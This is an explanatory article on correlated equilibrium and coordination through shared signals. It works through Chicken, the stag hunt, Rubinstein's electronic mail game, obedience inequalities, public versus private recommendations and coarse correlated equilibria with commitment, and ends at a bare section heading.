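# Shared signals and correlated equilibria: coordinating agents who hold private information

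## Why agents who know different things fail to coordinate

A shared signal is information that reaches several agents at once, or reaches each of them in linked form, and lets them coordinate their actions. At a traffic light, for example, drivers who see green go because drivers on the other road see red, and drivers who see red stop because going would probably cause a crash, so the light works even without police present. Economists and computer scientists study such arrangements within game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In 1974, Robert Aumann introduced the central idea by showing that players who act on linked random events can sometimes all do better than players who choose independently. The idea soon became known as correlated equilibrium, which is roughly a plan of linked recommendations from which no agent gains by departing.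 Forges and Ray (2024) trace the history of the idea and its name in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each picks its own action, and nobody can force it to pick another.

### Chicken and its equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much an agent wants an outcome, so that an agent unsure what will happen prefers the action with the highest average payoff. In Chicken, two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and each can yield or go. The row driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

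| | Column driver yields | Column driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row driver goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best reply is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other driver goes, yielding gives 2 and going gives 0, so the best reply is to yield. If the other driver yields, going gives 7 and yielding gives 6, so the best reply is to go. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent's action is a best reply to the rest. Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver acts randomly. In one, row goes and column yields, and in the other, row yields and column goes. Both drivers yielding gives the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by going.

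There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each driver takes each action with some probability. Suppose the other driver yields with probability *p*. Yielding then pays 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* on average, and going pays 7*p*. A driver will mix only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 2/3. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets the probabilities as each player's uncertainty about what the other will do, so the players don't have to randomize.

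Aumann also asks why anyone should expect players to choose a Nash equilibrium. One driver has a reason to play her part only if she believes the other will play his, and he has a reason to play his only if he believes she will play hers. Aumann finds this circular, and most puzzling in games with several equilibria, such as Chicken.

### Three kinds of failure

Both drivers in Chicken may understand the game perfectly and still crash, because neither can tell which equilibrium the other expects. The same problem arises in the battle of the sexes, where a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers a concert and the other a match. In Aumann's version, going to the same event gives 2 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, while an evening apart gives both nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their preferred event with probability 2/3. They meet with probability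 only 4/9, and each averages 2/3, less than the 1 that either could have had by agreeing to the other's preferred event. If they instead toss a coin that both can see, and go to the concert on heads and the match on tails, each averages 1.5 and neither has a reason to go elsewhere once the coin has landed.

In Chicken, a visible coin also prevents every crash, but each driver's average payoff is only 4.5, slightly below the mixed equilibrium. Doing better than the mixed equilibrium requires private recommendations, so that a driver who hears "yield" does not learn what the other driver heard.

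Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests coincide completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, so each has to guess what the other is guessing, and so on without end. They often meet anyway, because some place stands out to both of them, such as the coffee bar if both love cappuccino. People can also use a signal to make a place stand out.

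Agents can also fail to coordinate because each fears the other won't do his part. In the stag hunt, two hunters can hunt a stag together or each hunt hares alone. Suppose hares are worth 0 whatever the other hunter does, the stag is worth 1 to each if both turn up, and waiting for the stag alone is worth −2. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who thinks his partner will turn up with probability *p* expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 from the stag, so he needs *p* to be above 2/3 to prefer it to hares. If each hunter thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other will turn up, both hunt hares, which confirms their doubts.

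The prisoner's dilemma is a different problem, which better information cannot solve. In Aumann's numbers, two agents who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A coin flip that chose which agent cooperates while the other defects could in principle raise both to an average of 3, but the agent picked to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses David Hume's two farmers, who are in much the same position. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring it in. The one whose corn ripens later foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return her help once he has had it. Neither helps, and the corn rots even though each predicted the other correctly. Cooperation in both cases requires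 something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable contract, a penalty, or future dealings in which an agent would lose more than it gains by breaking a promise.

A designer can classify a real case by asking what an agent would do if it were certain that the others would cooperate (or yield), and what it would do if it were certain that they would not. A stag hunter would do the same as the others, a driver in Chicken would do the opposite, and an agent in a prisoner's dilemma would defect in both cases. Observing behaviour is often not enough to tell these cases apart, because a stag hunter who fears that the others won't cooperate acts just like an agent who would defect regardless. A designer who confuses the two will either build a useless signal or impose unnecessary penalties.

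### Private information: types, priors and Bayesian games

So far, every agent has known the whole game. Usually, each agent knows something the others do not, such as how urgent its trip is, how capable it is, or how dangerous it thinks the road is. If this private knowledge bears on payoffs, game theorists call it the agent's type.

The standard way to handle types comes from John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I–III* (1967), which treats the agents' differing beliefs as conditional probabilities from one basic distribution, called the common prior. In the resulting Bayesian game, chance draws a type for every agent from the common prior. Each agent learns only its own type and uses it to update its beliefs about the others, and then all of them act. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each type the agent might have had. In equilibrium,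 every type of every agent chooses an action that maximizes its expected payoff, given its beliefs and the other agents' strategies.

Suppose that the two hunters from the earlier example each wake up fit with probability 0.6, independently of each other, and that only the hunter himself knows whether he is fit. A lame hunter always hunts hares. Even if every fit hunter planned to hunt the stag, a fit hunter would expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 from joining in, so both hunt hares. On 36 mornings in 100, both are fit and would gain by hunting the stag together, but they don't. If the probability of being fit is 0.8, the expected payoff rises to +0.4 and hunting the stag together when fit becomes an equilibrium, although always hunting hares remains one too. If lameness tended to strike both hunters at once, for instance after a wet week, a fit hunter could infer that the other was probably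 fit too, so the prior has to cover both hunters' types jointly.

In this example, it would be enough to ask a hunter whether he is lame. A lame hunter gets 0 whatever he says, so he has no reason to lie. Two drivers in Chicken do have a reason to lie. If the driver with the more urgent trip gets to go, both will say their trip is urgent.

The common prior is the most contestable assumption in this framework. Aumann defends it by arguing that probabilities, unlike tastes, should depend on evidence, so people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different estimates. He also shows that without a common prior, both players in a zero-sum game can expect to win 3. Allowing such results makes almost any behaviour defensible, which leaves the theory with little guidance for a designer. But his defence concerns what rational agents ought to believe, and actual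 agents may believe something else. If they have pooled all their evidence about a danger and still disagree about its size, they do not share a prior in the sense the theory needs, and a signal designed on the assumption that they do may give some of them reason to ignore it.

### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but thinks nobody else has. When one student says it aloud, this mutual knowledge becomes common knowledge.

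People can act differently when they know that others know a fact than when they only know it themselves. Suppose two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither wipes her face at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her face at the first ring, so both wipe at the second. Both already knew the fact the cook announced, but only after the announcement did each know that the other knew it.

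Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked whether a long but finite chain of such knowledge is enough for coordination. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, works through the game with a fair coin. On tails, whoever takes the risky action gets −2, whatever the other does. On heads, the payoffs are those of the stag hunt above: 1 each for taking the risk together, −2 for taking it alone, and 0 for playing safe. Ann sees the coin, but Bob does not. On heads, Ann's computer sends Bob's a message. Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of being lost. Each player then sees on a screen how many messages their own computer has sent.

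If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the coin landed tails and she plays safe. If Bob's has sent nothing, either the coin landed tails (probability 1/2) or it landed heads and Ann's message was lost (probability 1/20). He therefore assigns probability 10/11 to tails. Even if he were sure that Ann would take the risk on heads, his expected payoff from taking it too would be (10/11)(−2) + (1/11)(1) = −19/11, so he plays safe.

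Suppose that Ann's computer has sent one message and received no answer. Either the message was lost, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation was lost, with odds of 10 to 9 in favor of the first. If Ann's message was lost, Bob's computer has sent nothing, and Ann has already worked out that he then plays safe. Taking the risk is therefore worth at most (10/19)(−2) + (9/19)(1) = −11/19 to her, so she plays safe too. If Bob's computer has sent one message and received no reply, he faces the same odds over whether Ann's count stopped at one. He knows that she plays safe in that case, so he also plays safe. The same argument applies at every higher count, so both players always play safe, even though both know that the coin fell heads once Bob's computer has sent its first message.

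A more reliable line would not help. When a player receives no further message, either their last message was lost or the reply to it was. The first is always slightly more likely, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. So the probability that the other player has got one step further stays below one half however reliable the line is, but with these payoffs, acting is worthwhile only if that probability is at least two thirds. If the loss from acting alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the required probability would fall to one third, and the chain of reasoning would no longer hold.

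Oddly, the confirmations are what prevent coordination. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Bob's sends nothing back. Ann believes the message arrived with probability 9/10, so if Bob acts whenever he receives it, acting on heads gives her an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Once Bob has the message, he can count on her to act. Each further round of confirmation gives one of them another possible missing reply to worry about.

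A public announcement creates common knowledge through a single event, so there is no last message left unconfirmed. If the coin lands on a table between Ann and Bob, each sees it and sees the other see it. It follows that each knows the other knows, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, called such an event a basis for common knowledge, meaning that anyone who knows of it thereby knows that everyone does. Ann and Bob can then take the risk together on heads. The announcement makes this better equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee it, so they may still both play safe.

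*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variants of Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can still fail when there are more than two players and they meet openly in smaller groups but never all together. A single source that gives both sides the same information works much better, even if some of its messages are lost. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator tells both players which game they are in, and they can coordinate on the risky joint action if messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs used here, and one message to each player that fails independently of the other's, messages must fail less than one time in three.

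The failure in Rubinstein's game may be less serious for a designer than it looks. Lederman points to a series of experiments in which many people take the risky action after a few messages, and he doubts that they are making a mistake. In his view, the failure comes from assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Suppose Bob has sent one message and gives a 60 per cent chance to Ann being someone who takes the risk after sending a single message, whether or not the expected payoff justifies it, and a 40 per cent chance to her being someone who takes it only after sending two. The chance that she has sent her second message is 9/19, so he expects her to take the risk with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19, which is above two thirds. The risky action is then worth 15/19 − 2 × 4/19 = 7/19 to him, and a perfectly rational Bob takes it. Players who are sure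 that they face someone like Bob can then also take the risk at higher message counts. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, goes further and argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people usually claim.

These objections seem right as far as they go. An agent can act once it is confident enough that the others will act, even without endless levels of knowledge about what the others know. The payoffs determine how confident it must be (two thirds for the hunters). Private messages can sometimes provide that confidence, but an event that everyone can see the others witnessing provides it more easily and relies less on guesses about how far the others reason.

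### The designer's questions

Anyone building or judging a signal should first identify the kind of failure, because some failures, such as a prisoner's dilemma, need a different remedy. The next decision is whether to send one message to everyone, which can also do harm, or a private recommendation to each agent, and how much to reveal. If the right advice depends on what the agents privately know, someone has to decide who must report what, and why they would report it honestly. The signal must then be computed from those reports and the payoffs, which is easy for two drivers and can be hard for a thousand. Someone or something has to run it, and the agents need grounds to believe that it runs as promised. Finally, a calculation showing that the agents should follow the signal is only part of the evidence that they will.

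## The conditions a recommendation must meet, and games where none helps

### From outside signals to recommendations

Aumann's 1974 definition starts from an ordinary game and adds a correlation device, which is any source of linked signals to several agents. Each agent observes part of the device's output before acting. The signals do not affect payoffs, but agents can base their actions on them. A strategy in this enlarged game assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, and a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game.

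Forges and Ray describe one of Aumann's devices, which picks A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. The row player learns only whether the output was A, and the column player learns only whether it was C. In Chicken, suppose the row driver goes on A and otherwise yields, while the column driver goes on C and otherwise yields. Then only the row driver goes on A, only the column driver goes on C, and both yield on B. They never crash, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

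Neither driver can gain by acting differently. If the row driver learns that the output was A, she knows he will yield, so going gives her 7 and yielding only 6. If she learns that it was not A, then B and C are equally likely, so he is as likely to yield as to go. Yielding then gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The column driver is in the same position, with C in place of A. Aumann's own example was a larger game with a third action for each player. Its Nash equilibria give each player 4, about 4.67 or about 2.43, so the device gives both players more than any Nash equilibrium does.

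This definition allows devices with any number of outputs, which agents may use in any way, so a designer could never check every possibility. Recommendations make the problem manageable. A mediator, meaning a person or program that runs the device, draws one combination of actions from a distribution that all the agents know, then tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every agent satisfies obedience, meaning that it gains nothing by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

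Take one agent. Let *p*(*a*, *s*) be the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to this agent and the combination *s* to the others, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the agent's payoff when everyone follows. Obedience requires, for every action *a* and every alternative *b*, that

Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations *s*. The bracket is what the agent gains by taking *a* instead of *b* when the others do *s*. The probabilities weight each gain by how often *a* and *s* occur together. Dividing the sum by the total probability of hearing *a* turns it into the agent's expected gain from obeying once it has heard *a*, and the division cannot change the sign. An agent with *m* actions has *m*(*m* − 1) such inequalities. The two drivers have four between them, and two agents with ten actions each would have 180. All of them concern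 one agent departing alone, so they give no protection against two agents who agree to depart together.

A designer can consider only recommendations without losing any achievable distribution of outcomes. For any device and any equilibrium of the game it enlarges, a mediator could observe the device's whole output, work out which action each agent's strategy assigns to it, and tell each agent only her own action. An agent told to yield may know less than she would have learned from the device, because several signals could have led her to yield. But yielding was a best reply after each of them, so it remains a best reply when she can't tell which occurred. Conversely, a recommendation is itself a signal, so every obedient plan of recommendations also meets the 1974 definition. The two forms therefore produce the same distributions of outcomes, although Forges and Ray note that the agents'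 beliefs when they act can differ.

For the same reason, a mediator should tell each driver only her own recommended action. If on B the mediator also told the row driver that the column driver was going to yield, the row driver would go, because she would get 7 instead of 6. Extra information about the device's output never makes obedience easier, and here it prevents the outcome for which both drivers most need the device.

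### Correlation without a device

In 1987, Aumann used almost the same argument to reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. He treats everything a player might be unsure about, including what the other players will do, as part of the state of the world. Each player has some information about the state and picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. If the players share a common prior, and it is common knowledge that they all choose this way, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. To prove this, Aumann treats the state of the world as the output of a device and each player's information as a signal from it. Rationality then means that no other action would give the player a higher expected payoff after that signal. He also proves the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way.

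Aumann's example of correlation without a mediator is two players who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect them to act alike but be unable to guess what they will do. To the third player, their actions are correlated even if the two have never spoken.

Hédoin's (2016) *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* points out that this result depends on the contested common prior. According to the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, rationality alone leads to a correlated equilibrium in which each agent may use its own probabilities, and the common prior makes those probabilities the same for everyone. Without it, the drivers in Chicken could use a visible coin to decide who goes while each is 99 per cent sure that it will favour him or her. Both will follow the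 coin once it lands, and beforehand each expects 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 2 = 6.95. Their expectations add up to 13.9, although no outcome of the game gives them more than 12 in total. Aumann observes that without a common prior, the players in any two-player game with no weakly dominated actions can each expect a payoff as close as you like to the highest in the game. An action is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

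Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, support Aumann's conclusion with a different argument that weakens the common prior assumption. They require that the players' behaviour, taken together, leave no arbitrage opportunity, meaning no set of bets that would guarantee an outsider a profit. The two overconfident drivers fail this test because an outsider could bet against both of them on the same coin and profit however it landed.

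The objection is serious for predictions that unaided agents will reach a correlated equilibrium. It matters less for a designer who builds a device, because agents can inspect the odds of a coin or a published program. They need to agree only on those odds and the payoffs, rather than on everything that might affect what the others do.

### Which devices work in Chicken

Chicken is small enough to find every device that works. Let *x* be the probability that the mediator recommends "yield" to both drivers, *r* the probability that only the row driver hears "go", *c* the probability that only the column driver hears "go", and *w* the probability that both do and crash. A driver who hears "yield" and obeys gives up 1 if the other driver yields (6 instead of 7) and gains 2 if the other goes (2 instead of 0). A driver who hears "go" and obeys gains 1 if the other yields and loses 2 if the other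 goes. The obedience inequalities are therefore:

| Driver | Hears "yield" | Hears "go" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row** | 2*c* − *x* ≥ 0 | *r* − 2*w* ≥ 0 |
| **Column** | 2*r* − *x* ≥ 0 | *c* − 2*w* ≥ 0 |

The table compares five distributions that satisfy all four inequalities, to show how much the choice of device matters. The last two columns give a driver's expected loss from disobeying each recommendation after hearing it.

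| Device | Both yield | Only row goes | Only column goes | Crash | Average payoff to each | Loss from disobeying "yield" | Loss from disobeying "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best device | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 | 1 |
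| Worst device | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6 | 2 | 0 |

With equal thirds, 2*c* − *x*, 2*r* − *x*, *r* − 2*w* and *c* − 2*w* all equal 1/3, so all four inequalities hold strictly. With the best device, the two "go" inequalities hold with a margin of 1/4 each, but the two "yield" inequalities hold with equality, since 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3. Both actions then give her an expected payoff of 14/3, so she is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

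Those two inequalities also show why no device can do better. Adding them gives *x* ≤ *r* + *c*, and since the probabilities add up to 1, both drivers can yield together at most half the time. A driver who hears "yield" obeys only because the other driver might be going. The drivers' combined payoff is 12*x* + 9(*r* + *c*), which is at most 9 + 3*x*. With *x* at most 1/2, the total is at most 10.5, or 5.25 each.

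A designer would probably not choose the best device, because it can fail if the payoff estimates are even slightly off. Suppose that going while the other driver yields is really worth 7.5 instead of 7. Under the best device, a driver who hears "yield" then does better by going. Under equal thirds she still does better by yielding, and would until the payoff from going alone rose above 8. At the original payoffs, equal thirds gives each driver an average of 0.25 less than the best device, but it keeps working under larger errors in the designer's estimates. A device in between, with *x* = 0.4 and *r* = *c* = 0.3, gives each driver an average of 5.1, and a driver who hears "yield" expects about 0.29 more from yielding than from going.

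The worst device causes a crash one time in five and gives both drivers a lower payoff than the visible coin or the mixed equilibrium would, yet neither driver can gain by disobeying it alone. A driver told to "yield" knows that the other is going, and a driver told to "go" is just willing to take the risk. Agents may therefore have no reason to depart from a plan even when it is bad for them. How good the plan is for them depends on what the mediator is trying to achieve.

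### Public signals and private recommendations

A public signal is a message that all agents observe and that they commonly know they all observe. After such a signal, no agent has private information from the device about what the others will do. Each agent's action must then be a best reply to the others' strategies for that signal, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. Different signals can lead to different Nash equilibria, with any probabilities the designer chooses, but a public signal can only average over them. In Chicken, the Nash equilibria have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 28/3 (about 9.33), so no public signal can raise the total above 28/3, while the best private device reaches 10.5.

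Private recommendations achieve more because they can include outcomes that an agent would deviate from if it knew they were happening. For example, the mediator can have both drivers yield half the time, as long as neither driver can tell when this is happening.

Sometimes all the agents gain if one of them can't see the shared signal. Aumann describes a game in which two players each choose between two actions and a third player chooses among three. If the third player picks his middle option, everyone gets 2 when the first two play top and left or bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. His other two options are bets on which of these matches occurs. Each pays him 3 if he is right, and the other two then get nothing. No Nash equilibrium pays any player more than 1. But suppose the first two players choose their match by a fair coin that the third player can't see. The middle option gives him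 a certain 2, while either bet gives him an average of 1.5, so he takes the middle option and everyone gets 2. If he could see the coin, he would bet every time, and the arrangement would fail.

*Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) studies an economy with two periods, two goods and two classes of people. Random events with no bearing on tastes, technology or resources can affect what happens in this economy only if two conditions hold. People must observe signals that are correlated but not identical, and at least one good must be a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises.

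### The set of correlated equilibria

Every obedience inequality is linear in the probabilities, so if two distributions satisfy an inequality, any weighted average of them does too. A designer who can run either of two devices can therefore also toss a coin to decide between them. The distributions that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that contains every point between any two of its points. The Nash equilibria of Chicken do not form a convex set, because a half-and-half average of the two equilibria without randomization is the visible coin, which independent drivers cannot reproduce. In Chicken, every workable device is a weighted average of the polytope's five corners: the two Nash equilibria without randomization, the mixed equilibrium, the best device and the worst device.

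Because the set has this shape, finding the device that maximizes the agents' total payoff, or any other weighted sum of payoffs, is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve efficiently when the game is small enough to write down. The shape also helps explain when correlation is likely to be useful. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an equilibrium that is not a corner can be improved on for almost any objective. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that, for all but exceptional payoffs, any Nash equilibrium in which three or more agents randomize is not a corner and can therefore be improved by correlation. This result doesn't cover Chicken, where only two drivers randomize. The mixed equilibrium there is a corner, but not the best one for the drivers.

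The set of correlated equilibria can also shrink to a single point, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken it has the largest possible dimension, because three of the four probabilities can vary freely within limits and the fourth is whatever remains. *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026) gives conditions under which the set must be either a single point or of the largest possible dimension. This would be useful to know because, in the second case, a designer can usually find a device that gives agents a strict reason to follow every recommendation.

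Every game with finitely many agents and actions has a correlated equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. In *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, Hart and Schmeidler prove this directly, using only the duality theory of linear inequalities, and extend the result to some infinite games that have no Nash equilibrium.

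The direct proof that a correlated equilibrium exists is easiest to follow as a game between a mediator and a critic. The mediator picks a combination of actions. The critic picks an agent, an action and a substitute for it, and wins whatever that agent would gain by switching. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over combinations against which no choice by the critic wins on average. By the minimax theorem, one exists if the mediator can hold the critic's average winnings to zero however the critic randomizes. The critic's probabilities describe how often each agent would switch from one action to another. The mediator can draw each agent's action, independently of the others, from a distribution that these switches leave unchanged. Each action then loses as much probability as it gains, so the critic wins nothing on average.

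### Ignoring the device

A device that satisfies every obedience inequality may still have no effect, because the inequalities only guarantee that agents who expect the others to follow will want to follow too. If each driver expects the other to ignore the mediator, the recommendation one driver hears carries no information about what the other will do, so she has no reason to pay attention to it. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium after a designer adds a device, with all the agents ignoring it.

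Some agents may prefer the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the signal. If the row driver has always gone first and everyone expects her to continue, she gets 7 every time, while the best device would give her 5.25. The column driver now gets 2 and would gain from the device, but he can't gain by following it alone, because if she goes regardless, he does worse whenever he follows a "go" signal. A designer who adds a signal to an established practice therefore has to change what the agents expect of one another, and those whom the practice favours may resist. The inequalities don't resolve this problem, but later evidence on whether people follow signals bears on it.

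### Games in which correlation adds nothing

The obedience inequalities also identify games where a signal does not help, even if agents fully understand and trust it. The clearest case is a game where every agent has a dominant action, one that does strictly better than any alternative whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, both terms in the obedience inequality for cooperating are negative, so the inequality can hold only if the mediator never recommends cooperation.

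Correlation can't raise anyone's payoff in a two-person zero-sum game either. One player's gain is the other's loss, and each player has an optimal strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. The two guarantees add up to zero. A player won't follow recommendations that average less than his guarantee, and he can't average more without pushing his opponent below hers. Aumann notes that every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of pairs of optimal strategies.

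The argument holds only for two players. Suppose two allies each choose heads or tails while a third player tries to guess their choice. If the allies match and he guesses wrong, he pays them 1 to split. Otherwise nobody pays. When the allies choose independently, they win at most a quarter of the time in any Nash equilibrium. If they share a coin he can't see, they can always match and win half the time. The signal doubles the most they can expect to win, and the third player loses everything they gain, so any assessment of a signal should include its effect on people who don't receive it.

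Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, identify a broader class of games, including some whose payoffs do not add up to zero. Strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which correlation cannot improve on any completely mixed Nash equilibrium, where every agent uses each of its actions with positive probability. This holds for many kinds of correlation scheme besides Aumann's.

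Correlation also doesn't help firms in a Cournot market, a standard model of competition in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of cournot oligopoly competition*, shows that if demand and costs are linear, the only correlated equilibrium is the unique Nash equilibrium, even when the firms have different costs. Yi (1997) extends the result to costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate as output grows, and to firms whose products differ somewhat.

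A market with two firms, no costs and a price of 12 minus total output shows why. A firm that expects its rival to produce *q* on average does best by producing (12 − *q*)/2. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3 instead, both would earn 18, but a firm that expected its rival to produce 3 would produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. Varying the recommendations doesn't help, because when a firm expects its rival's output to differ from 4, its own best output differs from 4 by half as much in the opposite direction. The largest departure from 4 that either firm would accept is therefore at most half the other's largest departure, which is possible only if neither firm ever departs from 4.

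Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, generalizes the result using a potential, a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. He assumes that payoffs are bounded and that any weighted average of two available actions is also available, as with quantities of output. The potential must also be smooth and concave, so that it has no separate peaks with a valley between them. Every correlated equilibrium is then a mixture of action combinations that maximize the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the sets of actions are compact (roughly, bounded and including their limits), there is only one correlated equilibrium.

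These conditions matter because Chicken also has a potential, yet correlation helps a great deal there. The potential is 0 when both drivers yield, 1 when exactly one goes and −1 when they crash, and when one driver switches, it changes by the same amount as that driver's payoff. Neyman's theorem does not apply because a driver can't choose a point halfway between yielding and going. A signal may be worth building when agents have to choose between two incompatible actions. It will probably change nothing by itself when they are choosing how much to do, each would do a little less when the others do more, and the potential is concave.

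### What commitment adds

When recommendations alone can't help, agents may still gain by binding themselves to a device in advance. Forges and Ray give an example from Moulin and Vial in which each player has three actions:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

For the row player, top is better than bottom whatever the column player does, so she never plays bottom. Once the column player rules out bottom, left is his best action against either of her two remaining actions. Her best action against left is top. Top and left is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, and it gives each player a payoff of 3.

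Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells on the diagonal (top-left, middle-centre or bottom-right) with probability 1/3 each. If both players follow the recommendations, each averages (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. Private recommendations would not achieve this, because each player would sometimes gain by deviating. When the row player is told "bottom", she knows he was told "right", and she can get 4 from top instead of 2. When he is told "centre", he knows she was told "middle", and he can get 4 from left instead of 2.

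But suppose each player must decide whether to accept the device before hearing anything, and must then do whatever it selects. If the row player refuses and the column player accepts, he will play left, centre or right with equal probability. Her best fixed choices are then top and middle, which each average 8/3, or about 2.67, whereas accepting gives her 4. The column player faces the same comparison, with left and right as his best fixed choices, so both accept.

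A distribution with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It requires, for every agent and every fixed action *b*, that

Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) × *u*(*b*, *s*),

where both sums now run over all of the agent's own recommendations *a* as well as the others' recommendations *s*. The left side is the average payoff from accepting the device, and the right side is the average payoff from refusing it and always playing *b*. In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026), the condition appears as the absence of any profitable switch before an agent observes its recommendation. Adding up the obedience inequalities for every *a*, with *b* held fixed, gives exactly this condition. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore also a coarse one. The reverse fails when a bad recommendation, such as "bottom", is offset by good ones that the agent would have had to give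 up by refusing.

Forges and Ray note that the two conditions are the same if every agent has only two actions. In Chicken, a driver who refuses the device and always goes changes her behaviour only when she would have heard "yield". Refusing in advance is therefore the same as disobeying "yield" later, so commitment gains the drivers nothing. To get more than 5.25 each, they would need different payoffs or a commitment that binds them even when they would rather refuse the device.

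In the three-action game, commitment raises each player's average payoff from 3 to 4, but it has to be enforced. The players could let the mediator move for them, or agree on a penalty for disobedience. No player can gain more than 2 by disobeying a recommendation, so a penalty of 2, imposed whenever a player disobeys, is enough to ensure that no one gains by disobeying. If the players obey, no penalty is collected. Unlike a signal alone, however, this scheme requires the designer to have a way to detect disobedience and collect the penalty.

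Forges and Ray report that Moulin and colleagues found substantial gains from this kind of commitment in a class of symmetric two-person games that includes models of duopoly and of paying for public goods. In these games, ordinary correlated equilibrium offers nothing beyond Nash equilibrium. Commitment doesn't help in every market, though. In the linear market described above, each firm could refuse the device and always produce 4. Write *T* for total output. For both firms to prefer accepting, their average combined profit, the average of *T*(12 − *T*), must be at least the average of 64 − 4*T*, the sum of what each would get by refusing alone. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives −(*T* − 8)², which is never positive, so total output must always be 8. Comparing acceptance with each firm's best refusal then fixes its average output at 4 and its profit at 16, the same as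 without a device.

The difference between the stronger and weaker conditions also matters for agents that learn by repeated play. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a common family of learning methods reaches coarse correlated equilibria, though people often say it reaches correlated equilibria. An agent trained this way may have no reason to refuse the whole plan but still have a reason to disobey a particular recommendation once it arrives.

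## The conditions when agents have private information

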